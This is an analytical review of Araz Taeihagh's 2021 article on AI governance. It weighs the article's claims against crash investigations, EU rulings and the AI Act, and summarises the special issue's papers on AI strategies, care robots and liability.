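# Araz Taeihagh's "Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (Policy and Society, 2021)

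## 2019 to 2021: how the article came about and how it framed AI's benefits and risks

Araz Taeihagh's *Governance of artificial intelligence* is a 21-page article on how governments can manage artificial intelligence (AI). *Policy and Society*, a peer-reviewed journal of policy studies, published it online on 4 June 2021 to open a special issue on the governance of AI and robotics. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and informal rules by which public and private bodies steer the development and use of AI. Taeihagh surveys AI's benefits and risks, explains why governments find it hard to control, reviews ways of governing it and summarises the seven other papers in the issue.

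The guest editor of a special issue usually writes an introduction like this one, surveying the theme and explaining what each paper adds. Taeihagh cites one that Corinne Cath wrote for an earlier collection, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He collected no new data for his own, and most of his statements about risk report what other scholars found or feared. He himself argues that AI governance was a "significantly underdeveloped area", and that governments needed both a better understanding of the risks and new structures for dealing with them.

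### From the workshop to publication

When the article appeared, Taeihagh headed the Policy Systems Group at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, part of the National University of Singapore (NUS). According to the school's *Our faculty* page, his Oxford doctorate was on developing policies for socio-technical systems (in which technology and social arrangements depend on each other), and he has worked at NUS since January 2018. He sits on the editorial board of *Policy and Society*. Much of his earlier research concerned autonomous vehicles, and many of the article's examples involve these vehicles or care robots.

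The special issue originated in a workshop on 30 and 31 August 2019. Taeihagh notes, citing Cath, that more than a dozen countries had released AI strategies in the first half of 2018. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the engineers' association IEEE issued the first edition of its design principles. Singapore had just unveiled a Model AI Governance Framework, which the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of the *S T Lee Public Policy Lecture, 2019* (2019) describes as "light touch" regulation within a boldly pro-innovation strategy. Documents like these were guidance without legal force, and Taeihagh discusses their limits later in the article.

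The introduction came out almost two years later. Another paper in the issue lists it as a 2020 work with "Robotics" in the title, so contributors evidently expected it sooner. Most of the literature Taeihagh draws on dates from 2016 to 2020, before chatbots built on large language models reached the general public.

### Machine learning and the limit to narrow AI

Older programs follow rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the developer instead supplies a large dataset and an outcome to predict, and the algorithm searches for variables that correlate with that outcome. An algorithm trained on past loans, for example, looks for details in the applications that correlate with repayment. The resulting rules depend on the data and can change as new data come in, so people typically cannot predict the system's decisions well in advance. Taeihagh traces several of AI's risks to this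 property.

Taeihagh limits the article and the special issue to narrow AI, which performs tasks in a specific domain, such as playing chess or recognising images and speech. General AI would be able to apply what it had learned to contexts that nobody had programmed in advance. Taeihagh reports that experts broadly agreed that existing systems fell short of human cognitive abilities, but he expects general AI to arrive eventually.

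That boundary no longer matches the technology. A single generative AI model can now draft a letter, write a program and analyse a document, so a chess program, which performs one task, is a poor guide to governing it. NUS reported in *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* (2026) that this breadth of use makes such models so attractive for the everyday work of government.

### The benefits, and who carries the risk

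Most of the benefits Taeihagh lists are reasons governments and firms want AI. Companies adopt it to cut costs and raise productivity, and he names manufacturing, logistics, services and shipping as industries it was already changing. Japan and Singapore backed surgical and assistive robots in healthcare, and autonomous vehicles in public transport, because they faced labour shortages and ageing populations. China, the United States and Russia invested in robots, drones and autonomous weapons for defence and geopolitical influence. He also lists benefits for individuals, such as greater mobility for elderly and disabled people.

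But he also argues that, in many instances, those who benefit from AI do not bear its risks, which pass to society or the state. He gives this one sentence and cites only a paper on regulating robots and a review of studies on automated vehicles, which is thin support for a general statement about AI. Vehicles do offer a clear example, though. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs*, point out that a manufacturer can raise its profits by programming a car to protect its passengers first. The manufacturer and the buyer benefit, while pedestrians face more danger without having agreed to it.

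### Situations outside the training data

A system that learned from examples may fail in situations unlike them, which engineers call corner cases. Developers can simulate many of these, but as Taeihagh observes, nobody can foresee them all, and a system may respond very differently to two almost identical inputs.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives a sense of the scale of the problem. The researchers built VeriVis, a tool that takes an image, generates every version of it that a given change can produce, such as a slight rotation or a shift in brightness, and checks whether a vision system's output stays acceptable on all of them. A self-driving car, for instance, should not steer very differently on the same road because the light has changed. The number of versions is finite because pixels take whole-number values, but it grows quickly.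 For an image 299 pixels square, rotations of up to two degrees either way can require 95,496 checks. The researchers found thousands of violations across fifteen vision systems, and on average could verify the tested property for only about 32% of the images. Even a successful check covers only one image and one kind of change, so it gives no guarantee about other images.

Taeihagh's own illustration is less sound. He writes that fatal crashes had resulted from "trials" of Tesla's partially autonomous cars, because the system misinterpreted unique environmental conditions that had not come up in testing. He names no crash and cites no source for this, but his previous sentence cites Pei and colleagues, who mention a fatal Tesla crash and blame the system's failure to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Their description fits the crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, in which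 a Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph into the side of a truck turning across the highway.

*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation of the crash, records that the driver had bought the car new in 2015 and was travelling from one job to the next, so the crash did not happen during a trial. The conditions were also ordinary. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. The investigators concluded that the car's automation failed to detect the truck, and that Tesla had not designed it to detect traffic crossing from the side.

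The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reached a similar view, reporting no defect in the system in its *ODI Resume* (2017). Its investigators had surveyed a dozen carmakers, none of which said that its automatic brakes were designed for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. They also cited tests published in 2011 in which such brakes had coped badly with crossing traffic. This was therefore a known limit of the product, not something that testing had missed. The way the camera's software classified objects partly supports Taeihagh's explanation. It used a large set of images of vehicles seen from behind, and NHTSA says in a footnote that the side of a trailer would not have counted as a "true" target in that set. The input was unlike the training data, but the word "trials" is wrong and "unique" conditions is misleading.

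The crash is better evidence for another risk Taeihagh describes in the same paragraph, automation bias. This is people's tendency to give automated decisions too much credit because they seem objective, and to grow careless as a result. The Williston driver had Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. NTSB investigators could not establish why he was inattentive, but they read his pattern of use as overreliance and named it in the probable cause alongside the truck driver's failure to give way. They also faulted a design that let him disengage from driving for so long. After a second fatal crash of the same type, at Delray Beach in 2019, they again cited overreliance and a design that permitted it.

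The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to tell whether the driver is paying attention. If the deaths had come from trials, the obvious remedy would have been stricter testing before sale.

### Discrimination

Taeihagh describes two ways a machine-learning system can come to treat groups unequally. Data from an unequal society reflect its inequalities, and an algorithm that searches for correlations will find and repeat them. Even without faulty data, designers can introduce bias through their own choices, including the choice of goal. Lim and Taeihagh discuss a car programmed to minimise total injury in a crash, which might steer towards a motorcyclist wearing a helmet because he would be hurt less. This would penalise people for taking precautions.

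Deleting sensitive attributes such as race or gender from the data often fails to remove bias, because other variables can stand in for them. In an invented example, 80 of the 100 people in group A live in district 1, as do 20 of the 100 people in group B. A lender that never sees anyone's group approves every applicant from district 1 and rejects everyone else. If all 200 people apply, the lender accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

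The address largely substitutes for the deleted attribute. Someone who guessed "A" for every resident of district 1 and "B" for everybody else would be right 160 times out of 200. Lim and Taeihagh explain that American law separates disparate treatment, where the decision-maker intends to discriminate or formally applies different rules to different groups, from disparate impact, where the results differ between groups. This lender applies one rule to everybody, but the impact still differs between the groups by four to one.

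The example does not specify whether living in district 1 also predicts repayment. If it does, a lender that ignores the district will predict repayment less accurately and either lose money or turn away people who would have repaid. Taeihagh reports that this tension between equity and efficiency is a dominant concern in discussions of fairness, and he leaves the right balance open to debate.

### Privacy and surveillance

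Many AI systems need personal data to work. An autonomous vehicle needs its passenger's destination, and a care robot may have to record a patient's condition. The risk Taeihagh describes arises when someone reuses this data for another purpose. A company could mine travel records to target advertisements at passengers, and a government agency could use them to track people's movements. Workplace robots can monitor employees' performance. He considers it unresolved who owns such data and how developers should build robots that comply with privacy law.

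The evidence here differs from the crash investigations because Taeihagh mostly describes what the collected data would make possible. Several of his examples, including passenger tracking, are explicitly about potential uses.

### Loss of human autonomy

When a system makes decisions for people, they may lose some control over their own lives. Taeihagh begins with the personalisation algorithms of digital platforms, which select what users see based on their past preferences. Users still choose, but from a narrower range of information.

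A care robot built to keep a patient safe may restrict the patient's movements too much, reducing both freedom and dignity. But a patient may also move about more freely knowing that a robot is watching for falls. Taeihagh mentions both effects and says that studies had yet to examine how to balance them. He does not estimate the net effect.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine would use lethal force without a human judging whether that particular killing was lawful or moral. Another worry is that adaptive systems are hard to control, so a single failure could cause far more casualties or escalate a crisis. Supporters expect these weapons to make combat more precise and reliable. Greater precision would address some of the worry about accidents, but not the objection to delegating the decision to kill. The loss of control also complicates legal liability, which normally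 assumes that a human operator directs the machine.

### Job loss

On employment, Taeihagh relies largely on a 2017 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne and a 2018 World Economic Forum report. The argument is that machines do best at routine cognitive work, which makes up much of many middle-skilled jobs. They do less well at manual service work that requires physical adaptability, and at engineering and scientific work that requires creative intelligence. Taeihagh infers that middle-skilled jobs would disappear while wages rose at both ends of the skill scale, and that inequality could grow as a result.

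The claim about high-skilled work no longer holds up well. It assumed that machines cannot easily replicate creative intelligence, but by 2026 AI systems write working software and prove new mathematical theorems. NUS also describes generative AI as attractive for everyday government work, which includes a good deal of professional writing and analysis. This doesn't establish that engineers or scientists have lost their jobs, since an employer can give a task to software and keep the person who used to do it, and cheaper work may find more buyers. But it removes the reason for treating these occupations as relatively safe, which was one basis for the forecast that their wages would pull away from those in the middle. The claim about low-skilled service work depends instead on the difficulty of giving machines physical adaptability, and progress in writing and mathematics is little evidence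 of progress there.

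## June 2021: why AI is hard to govern, and the ways of governing it that the article reviewed

Taeihagh starts from the problem that it is hard for a government to say what an AI policy should achieve when nobody can predict well what the systems will do. The article then adds obstacles that come from companies and legislatures, and reviews remedies other scholars had proposed. The EU has since passed laws that relate to several of these remedies.

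### Opacity and the right to an explanation

Some systems are opaque because they are complex. A model may combine so many variables that no one can follow how it reached a result. An official then cannot check whether the result was lawful, and someone denied a loan doesn't know what to dispute. Legislators can order developers to explain their systems, but Taeihagh writes that even experts cannot interpret how certain outputs arise. He adds that making an algorithm more explainable means simplifying it, which reduces its accuracy.

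The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed that trade-off in 2019. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as a person's age or number of past offences, a simple model that people can read often predicts about as well as a complex one. If she is right, a company that scores borrowers with an opaque model could usually have used a readable one, and a regulator could ask it to show that a readable model would do worse. Her argument is weaker for images and speech, where the raw data are pixels and sound.

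Other systems are opaque because their developers keep them secret to prevent cyber-attacks or protect trade secrets, and intellectual property law supports this secrecy. Taeihagh therefore expected little from the explanations required by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. He also thought most people lacked the technical knowledge to use an explanation and were unwilling to pay someone who had it.

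A dispute over a phone contract later tested these doubts. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how, the company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her showed very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that an Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. The company still disclosed nothing more, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the decision.

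In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a mechanism worked and of the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must describe which personal data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), one suitable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome.

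A company can do this without understanding how its model works internally. For example, the invented lender that approves only residents of district 1 could rerun a rejected application with a district 1 address and tell the applicant that it passes with that change. So even if Taeihagh is right that experts cannot trace some outputs, an applicant can still get an explanation that helps her object.

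The ruling also limits secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access when it would reveal such a secret. But the right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect the person. It is also slow to enforce. The European ruling came more than five years after the Austrian decision, and the national court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose.

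### Liability for unpredictable systems

Liability law usually treats a machine as a tool. If a crane drops its load, a court looks to the operator or the manufacturer because it assumes that people controlled the crane. This assumption is weaker for a system that adapts its own rules. Taeihagh concludes that people cannot always bear responsibility for such a system's behaviour, and that manufacturers and programmers cannot anticipate many of its errors. Governments must then decide how far each company in the supply chain is liable for an accident. They need to impose enough liability to protect the public, but too much can discourage companies from improving the technology.

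This argument moves too quickly from unpredictability to a gap in liability. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took care, so it can still be liable for an error it did not foresee. The victim's harder task is to prove the defect when the evidence is inside an opaque system that the manufacturer controls. Some accidents, such as the Williston crash, result from a known limit of the product rather than unpredictable behaviour.

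The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes defects easier to prove. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, but the victim shows that one is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. These rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so in early December 2026 no court had applied them to an AI system.

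Fragmented data also make it harder to tell who is responsible. Organisations often keep data in incompatible systems, so nobody can follow the data from collection to decision. Taeihagh adds that when organisations share data they also share roles, which obscures who caused what. Suppose a hospital records its patients, a contractor labels the recordings and a manufacturer uses them to train a care robot. If the robot ignores a fall, each can blame the others. The Austrian customer faced a simple version of this problem, since one company refused her the contract and another had calculated the score.

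### Why laws come late and stay vague

Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple know far more about their systems than regulators do, and have more resources for studying them. Regulators who do not understand a technology struggle to apply existing law to it or draft new law. By the time they have learned enough, the technology has changed. According to Taeihagh, they respond with laws too general to regulate it effectively. Lawmakers may also leave programmers' duties vague on purpose so that companies can keep experimenting and improving their code, but programmers can then evade responsibility for what it does.

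Taeihagh concludes that the "four governing resources" governments traditionally use are no longer sufficient, but he does not list them. In policy studies the phrase usually refers to the political scientist Christopher Hood's classification of government tools into information, legal authority, money and organisation. Governments still have legal authority over AI companies, but they need information to use it well, and the companies have most of that information.

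Others call law's lag behind technology the pacing problem. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, illustrate it with the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before chatbots became popular. General-purpose models, which can serve many applications, did not fit the proposed risk categories, and legislators had to add rules for them partway through the legislative process. Reuel and Undheim argue that the law might have been largely ineffective for these models if they had spread after it passed.

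A precise rule can also go out of date. The Act uses training computation, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. Reuel and Undheim object that better algorithms could produce equally capable models with less computation, and that developers could keep their training just below the threshold. Article 51 empowers the Commission to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, so Reuel and Undheim are incorrect when they write that the law has no provision for revisiting it. Legislators can therefore avoid some of the vagueness Taeihagh describes by writing a specific rule and delegating its updating, although the Commission still has to know when the threshold needs changing.

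### How policymakers frame AI

How officials describe a problem affects whether it reaches the policy agenda, how urgent it seems and what they do about it. Taeihagh considers this a neglected part of AI governance. For example, treating the Williston crash as a failure of testing leads to different remedies from treating it as overreliance by the driver. Ethical priorities matter in the same way, since policymakers who rank privacy above safety will want a different care robot from those who rank safety first.

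Taeihagh wants public debate about these choices, with a separate discussion for each context in which people use AI. He also wants early framing to avoid amplifying fears about new technology. This second aim needs some caution because he reports elsewhere in the article that large technology companies have influenced how people frame AI, through lobbying and seats on governments' expert groups. These companies have products to sell and may well describe justified worries as amplified fears.

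### Soft law

Soft law consists of guidelines, standards and codes that create expectations but are not directly enforceable. Examples include Singapore's model framework and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. The advantage of soft law is that the body that wrote it can amend it quickly, without waiting for a legislature. Taeihagh notes that governments had used the same approach for earlier emerging technologies.

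Companies can ignore voluntary rules, and there is often no uniform standard for enforcing them. Guidelines also multiply, and those for different sectors may follow different principles. If the guidelines for hospitals and transport differ in this way, the developer of a vision system used in both may have to build it to two standards or choose the easier one.

Another danger is regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent towards the interests of the regulated industry. Regulators need expertise that the companies have, so the companies help to write the rules. The opacity of machine learning strengthens the companies' position, because they can present their deep involvement as a technical necessity and the public sees little of the choices they make. This is a plausible account of how capture could occur, but to establish that it did, researchers would have to compare what companies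 asked for with what the final rules contained. Taeihagh calls for more research on who shapes AI policy and whose values it reflects.

Reuel and Undheim see soft law as a way to test rules before they become binding, but a poor substitute for binding rules. The EU's approach fits this view. It issued ethics guidelines in 2019, proposed a law in 2021 and adopted a binding act in 2024.

### Hybrid governance

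Hybrid governance divides the work of regulation between the state and non-state bodies, for example by combining industry standards with public oversight. Taeihagh names three forms (co-regulation, enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation) but doesn't define them. All three are established terms in the study of regulation, and they differ in who writes the rules and what the state checks.

For example, a government might want care robots to stop before they injure a patient. Under co-regulation, the manufacturers' association might write a common safety standard, which a public authority approves and backs with legal force. Under enforced self-regulation, each manufacturer writes rules for its own robots, and the regulator approves the rules and can punish the company for breaking them. Under meta-regulation, the regulator mainly inspects how the company manages risk, including whether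 it records near misses, investigates them and corrects its robots.

These arrangements use the industry's knowledge without relying entirely on its goodwill. But they leave the information problem unsolved, because a regulator that does not understand the robots can approve a weak standard or accept thorough records of the wrong hazards. The scholars Taeihagh cites therefore call for continual assessment of the balance of power between public and private bodies.

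The AI Act divides the work in a similar way. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies write the technical detail. Those bodies fell behind schedule, and in 2025 the Commission cited the missing standards as one reason for proposing to postpone the requirements.

### Adaptive governance

Under adaptive governance, legislators plan to revise a law repeatedly as new information arrives, rather than leaving it alone for years, as they often do. The idea came from environmental policy, where officials also manage systems they do not fully understand. Taeihagh's examples include laws that require regular risk assessments, guidelines written together with the people they affect, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and regulators try out a product or a rule under supervision with some requirements relaxed. A sandbox also reduces the information gap, because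 the regulator watches the system at work before deciding on permanent rules.

Taeihagh is careful about the benefits, writing only that adaptive approaches are "purported" to help governments find risks early. Reuel and Undheim are much more enthusiastic, but they also set out four risks:

- Fast revision may leave loopholes and too little oversight. They suggest several layers of oversight, including reviews by third-party boards.
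- Regulators in a hurry may analyse too little. The researchers would schedule periods of in-depth study and public consultation.
- Businesses may not know which rules will apply next year. Sandboxes, published timetables and transition periods would help.
- Industry may capture the process. Here their list offers no comparable fix, though elsewhere they propose public money and computing power for independent experts.

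The last risk seems the most serious, because every revision is another chance to lobby, and large companies can best afford to lobby each time. Reuel and Undheim would keep binding minimum standards throughout and let regulators revise the details. This protects the public better than a purely voluntary system, as long as the revisions do not lower the minimum.

The AI Act has already been amended once. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable guide that its research service updated in October 2026, the law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The Act also requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, which Taeihagh had listed as an experiment.

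The Council, which represents the member states, gave the amendments final approval in June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the deadline for standalone high-risk systems moved back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duties, such as risk management and human oversight, did not change for the standalone systems. Rules on telling people that they are dealing with an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. The amendments also eased obligations for smaller organisations and extended the restrictions on harmful uses to non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the public policy scholar Philip Haynes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act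 implementation*.

The new restrictions look like adaptive governance, since legislators responded to a harm that had become more prominent. The postponement does not, because the EU changed the deadlines before the high-risk duties had applied to anyone and so had no experience of how they worked. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she objects that the revision left the substance unchanged. Someone who thinks the duties are right would object to the delay instead.

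### Governance by design

Regulators can also have developers build a rule into the system's code. Taeihagh takes his example from *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017). A robot with a camera could automatically blur faces, so that nobody can use its recordings to sort people by ethnicity or other sensitive characteristics. It could also delete recordings after a set time and block third parties from certain kinds of data. The robot would then comply every time it records, even if no inspector checks it.

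A rule such as "delete after 30 days" is easy to code because the program only has to track time, but many legal rules have exceptions that call for judgement. Suppose a hospital robot blurs every face before saving an image, and a visitor injures a patient. The hospital might have a lawful reason to identify the visitor, but the only recording shows a blurred face. The programmer could add an exception for emergencies, but somebody would have to define an emergency in advance.

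Developers can also follow a coded rule while defeating its purpose. The robot might delete its video on time but keep a profile of the patient's habits computed from the video. Taeihagh warns that the opacity of machine learning can hide such manipulation. Governance by design therefore still needs inspectors, who would have to check that the required function is present and examine what the system retains and infers.

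### Frameworks for combining the tools

In 2017, Urs Gasser and Virgílio Almeida proposed dividing AI governance into three layers. In Taeihagh's summary, the technical layer covers a system's processes and data, the second covers its ethical design, and the third covers its effects on society, together with regulation and legislation. For the care robot, the format and storage of recordings would belong to the technical layer, the balance between safety and freedom of movement to the second, and liability for injuries to the third. The scheme helps to sort problems, but many fall into more than one layer. Face blurring, for example, is a technical function that serves an ethical aim and may be required by law.

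Engineers say there is a human in the loop when a person supervises a system and can correct it. Iyad Rahwan's "society-in-the-loop" extends this idea to society as a whole, which would first agree on the values AI should follow and on how to distribute its benefits and burdens. The public, rather than the manufacturer, would then decide whether a car should protect its passengers before pedestrians. Agreement is difficult because passengers and pedestrians have opposed interests. A majority could also vote to put the risk on a minority. Companies should not make such decisions alone, but Rahwan's proposal needs a fair procedure for people who continue to disagree.

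At the international level, the choice is between one central institution and many separate ones. Taeihagh credits Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp with a framework for centralising a fragmented system, in which an institution would monitor and coordinate national approaches. He also reports their concern that a central body may be slow and adapt poorly to risks that change quickly. Their paper *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) treats centralisation as an open question and draws arguments on both sides from the history of other international regimes. Their concern about slowness suggests that centralisation would conflict with adaptive governance, because many governments would have to agree to each revision of a global rule.

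Taeihagh finds that such frameworks give too little detail on implementation, including which part of a government should lead. Reuel and Undheim later offered a partial answer: place AI specialists in the agencies that regulate each sector, appoint a central AI officer for problems that cross sectors, and set up committees inside government that invite outside experts to review the rules regularly. A law could create a shorter process for making the committees' recommendations binding. Budgets and procedures would depend on the country.

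## The seven papers that the article introduced

Taeihagh summarises the issue's seven other papers one by one, without grouping them. Two concern AI strategies, one proposes a way of analysing AI governance, two concern care robots and two concern law. He mostly describes their aims, and some of his descriptions do not match the published papers. He also refers to two papers by titles that changed before publication, so he probably worked partly from earlier drafts.

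### AI strategies

Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, studied how AI policy documents present governance. Taeihagh writes that they drew on more than 60 strategies from around the world. The published study uses 49 documents from 2016 to 2018, all available in English and all from the EU, the United States or international organisations in those regions.

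The researchers looked for policy frames, which are stories about what has gone wrong and how to put it right. In these documents, the problem is that a few large companies dominate AI development and neglect society's needs. The remedy is a more active state and more public involvement.

The state is supposed to both promote AI and guarantee protection against its risks. For example, a 2018 French report called for the state to drive the change and set an example, while a British parliamentary group wanted the government to decide what AI can and cannot do. Ulnicane and colleagues interpret this combination as an attempt to appeal to both sides of the public controversy. The two roles can conflict, because a government that has invested money and prestige in a national AI industry has a reason to regulate it lightly.

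The paper also expresses scepticism about public involvement. The documents present it as a cure for bias, inequality and concentrated power, but barely mention its known difficulties. Consultation is expensive, people disagree, and vested interests can take it over. The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members, chosen through an open process, and industry representatives still dominated it. Critics called its guidelines "ethics washing", meaning that companies talk about ethics to delay or avoid binding rules. The EU later adopted a binding law, though the guidelines may have delayed it.

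Ulnicane and colleagues point out that governments could have written health or climate strategies and asked where AI would help, instead of writing AI strategies and looking for uses. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied rhetoric, and they leave what officials actually did to later work.

In *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, Radu (2021) asked how governments divide governance between themselves and the private sector. She analysed twelve national strategies released between 2017 and 2019, including those of China, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. All except the Chinese and American strategies emphasised ethical principles, and the twelve strategies placed very few limits on developing or using AI.

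Governments gave themselves broad roles, such as leading the world in AI or protecting technological sovereignty, but were vague about how they would perform them. Many planned new councils without clearly defining their powers. Radu calls this vagueness "functional indetermination" and considers it deliberate. Her evidence that the strategies are vague is good, but she cannot establish intent from the texts alone. Officials may not have decided, or ministries may have disagreed. Interviews with the people who drafted the strategies would have helped settle the question.

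She reports that the South Korean committee had 25 members from the private sector and 5 government officials, and that a former chief executive of Nokia worked with the team that drafted Finland's strategy. Industry generally held at least a third of the seats on the bodies that oversaw AI policy, while campaign groups had less representation. This shows that companies had access, but not that they captured the policy.

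*The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023), a later study of national strategies, found clearer differences between countries. EU countries generally emphasised control, whereas the UK, the United States and Ireland emphasised promotion and gave the private sector the leading role. Ulnicane and colleagues looked for themes common to all their documents, so their account of a state that both promotes and protects may hide such differences. Radu studied mostly rich countries, which had published their strategies first. She has since written a World Bank working paper on governments around the world, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (2026).

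### Artificial agents

Gahnberg (2021), in *What rules?*, argues that whether a system needs governing depends on the authority people delegate to it and what it can do with that authority in a particular setting, rather than on its "intelligence". For example, a simple program that sets insurance premiums for millions of people may need more oversight than an advanced one that only plays chess.

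He takes his definition from a standard AI textbook, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as a robot's motors. The textbook describes every agent by four properties, and Gahnberg sorts rules by the property they affect:

- **Performance measure:** what counts as success. A German ethics commission recommended that self-driving cars should not distinguish between potential victims by age or gender.
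- **Environment:** where the agent operates. Volvo's trial of autonomous cars in Gothenburg was limited to 50 km of road, and some online poker sites ban bots altogether.
- **Actions:** what the agent may do. Twitter allowed bots but did not let them like posts automatically.
- **Percepts:** what information the agent receives. Data protection law can keep certain personal data from a system that selects advertisements.

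This makes it easier to see which part of a system a rule would change. After the Williston crash, for example, investigators recommended restricting driver-assistance systems to suitable conditions, which affects the environment, and monitoring drivers better, which affects percepts. A manufacturer could do both without changing the car's goals.

Some rules are hard to classify. Gahnberg treats a norm against "killer robots" as a rule about the performance measure, because harming people counts as success for these weapons. But a weapon that waits for a human to approve each shot can have the same goal. People who object to delegating the decision to kill want a rule about actions, one that limits what the machine may do on its own. Such a rule would allow the weapon that waits for approval, which a ban on the goal would prohibit.

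The paper is conceptual, and Gahnberg says further study is needed to determine whether people obey the rules he lists. He expects the scheme to cover future systems, since it does not depend on how intelligent they seem. The scheme is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because each user sets a new task and the developer cannot list all the settings in which people will use it.

### Care robots

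In *Governing the adoption of robotics and autonomous systems in long-term care*, Tan and Taeihagh (2021) studied Singapore, where a quarter of citizens are projected to be 65 or older by 2030. They interviewed 25 people between March and May 2019, including practitioners, policymakers, academics and nursing home managers.

In his introduction, Taeihagh says that the paper assesses how the government's choice among six strategies influenced its policy: no response, prevention, precaution, control, toleration and adaptation. The paper instead organises its analysis around nine risks and ethical issues, from safety and liability to social isolation and deception. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) later described a move from no response to adaptive governance for Singapore's autonomous vehicles.

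Singapore had no rules specifically for care robots, although its health regulator licensed medical devices in general. The government funded trials, and one centre tested robots in a mock ward where doctors, nurses and therapists played staff or patients. Tan and Taeihagh call this a regulatory sandbox approach, but they do not identify any requirement that regulators relaxed for the trials. "Pilot programme" would be more accurate.

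According to one interviewee, operators often took the blame when a robot misbehaved, even if the cause was a manufacturing or programming fault. If this account is typical, responsibility may fall on someone who had no means of fixing the fault, whereas the usual worry about liability is that nobody will be responsible for an unpredictable machine.

Some interviewees thought it deceptive or dehumanising to give an older person a robotic pet, such as a robot seal, while others did not mind as long as it improved the person's wellbeing. Tan and Taeihagh cite an Australian trial with 415 nursing home residents in which a plush toy was slightly better value for money than the robot seal, so judging by results does not clearly favour the robot.

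Many interviewees expected robots to do routine work and leave staff more time for personal care. At one nursing home, two automated vehicles that delivered meals saved up to US$12,000 a month. Large job losses among local staff seemed unlikely because Singapore relies heavily on foreign care workers, and robots might reduce this reliance. That may reassure Singaporean nurses, but foreign workers could lose their jobs instead.

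*Exploring governance tensions of disruptive technologies* (Dickinson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports more doubt about the promised benefits. The team interviewed 35 people in Australia and New Zealand: 13 from government, 12 academics and other commentators, 5 care providers and 5 technology suppliers. One supplier predicted that a care company that saved on cleaners would keep the money rather than hire occupational therapists. Managers decide how to use such savings, and neither team measured what care homes did with the time and money they saved.

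The paper describes three tensions, which Taeihagh calls dilemmas. One is between independence and surveillance. Monitoring can help older people live at home for longer, but it also exposes their lives to others. An interviewee described a facility where bed sensors revealed that residents were having sex, because the weight on a bed sometimes doubled. One resident's children mistakenly complained that her sensor was broken, and families who learned that their parents were having sex tried to stop it. A rule against selling data to outside companies would not have protected these residents, because the information went to their own families.

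Another tension concerns human relationships. A robot can remind someone with dementia of the same thing a thousand times without losing patience, but staff may come to rely on it and spend less time with residents. Interviewees disagreed about whether a robot can care for people. Some considered human contact essential to care and were uncomfortable with robots touching people. Many preferred to see robots as tools that support human carers.

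Dickinson and colleagues recommend responsive regulation. Companies and care providers would first regulate themselves and one another, and the government would intervene more strongly if problems persisted. The government would offer information and financial incentives as well as impose penalties. The approach also requires a party other than the state and business, to make regulatory capture harder.

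The people who receive care are an obvious choice for this role, but neither team interviewed them. Dickinson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their funder was mainly interested in public servants and experts at that stage. Some of the professionals in Singapore thought that older people were relaxed about privacy, but the researchers had no interviews with older people to check this against.

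### Liability and disclosure

In *Law and tech collide*, Leiman (2021) considers who should compensate people injured on the road. Taeihagh's summary refers mainly to automated vehicles, but Leiman is particularly concerned with driver-assistance systems in cars already on sale, like the one involved in the Williston crash. These systems can brake or steer, but a human is supposed to supervise them.

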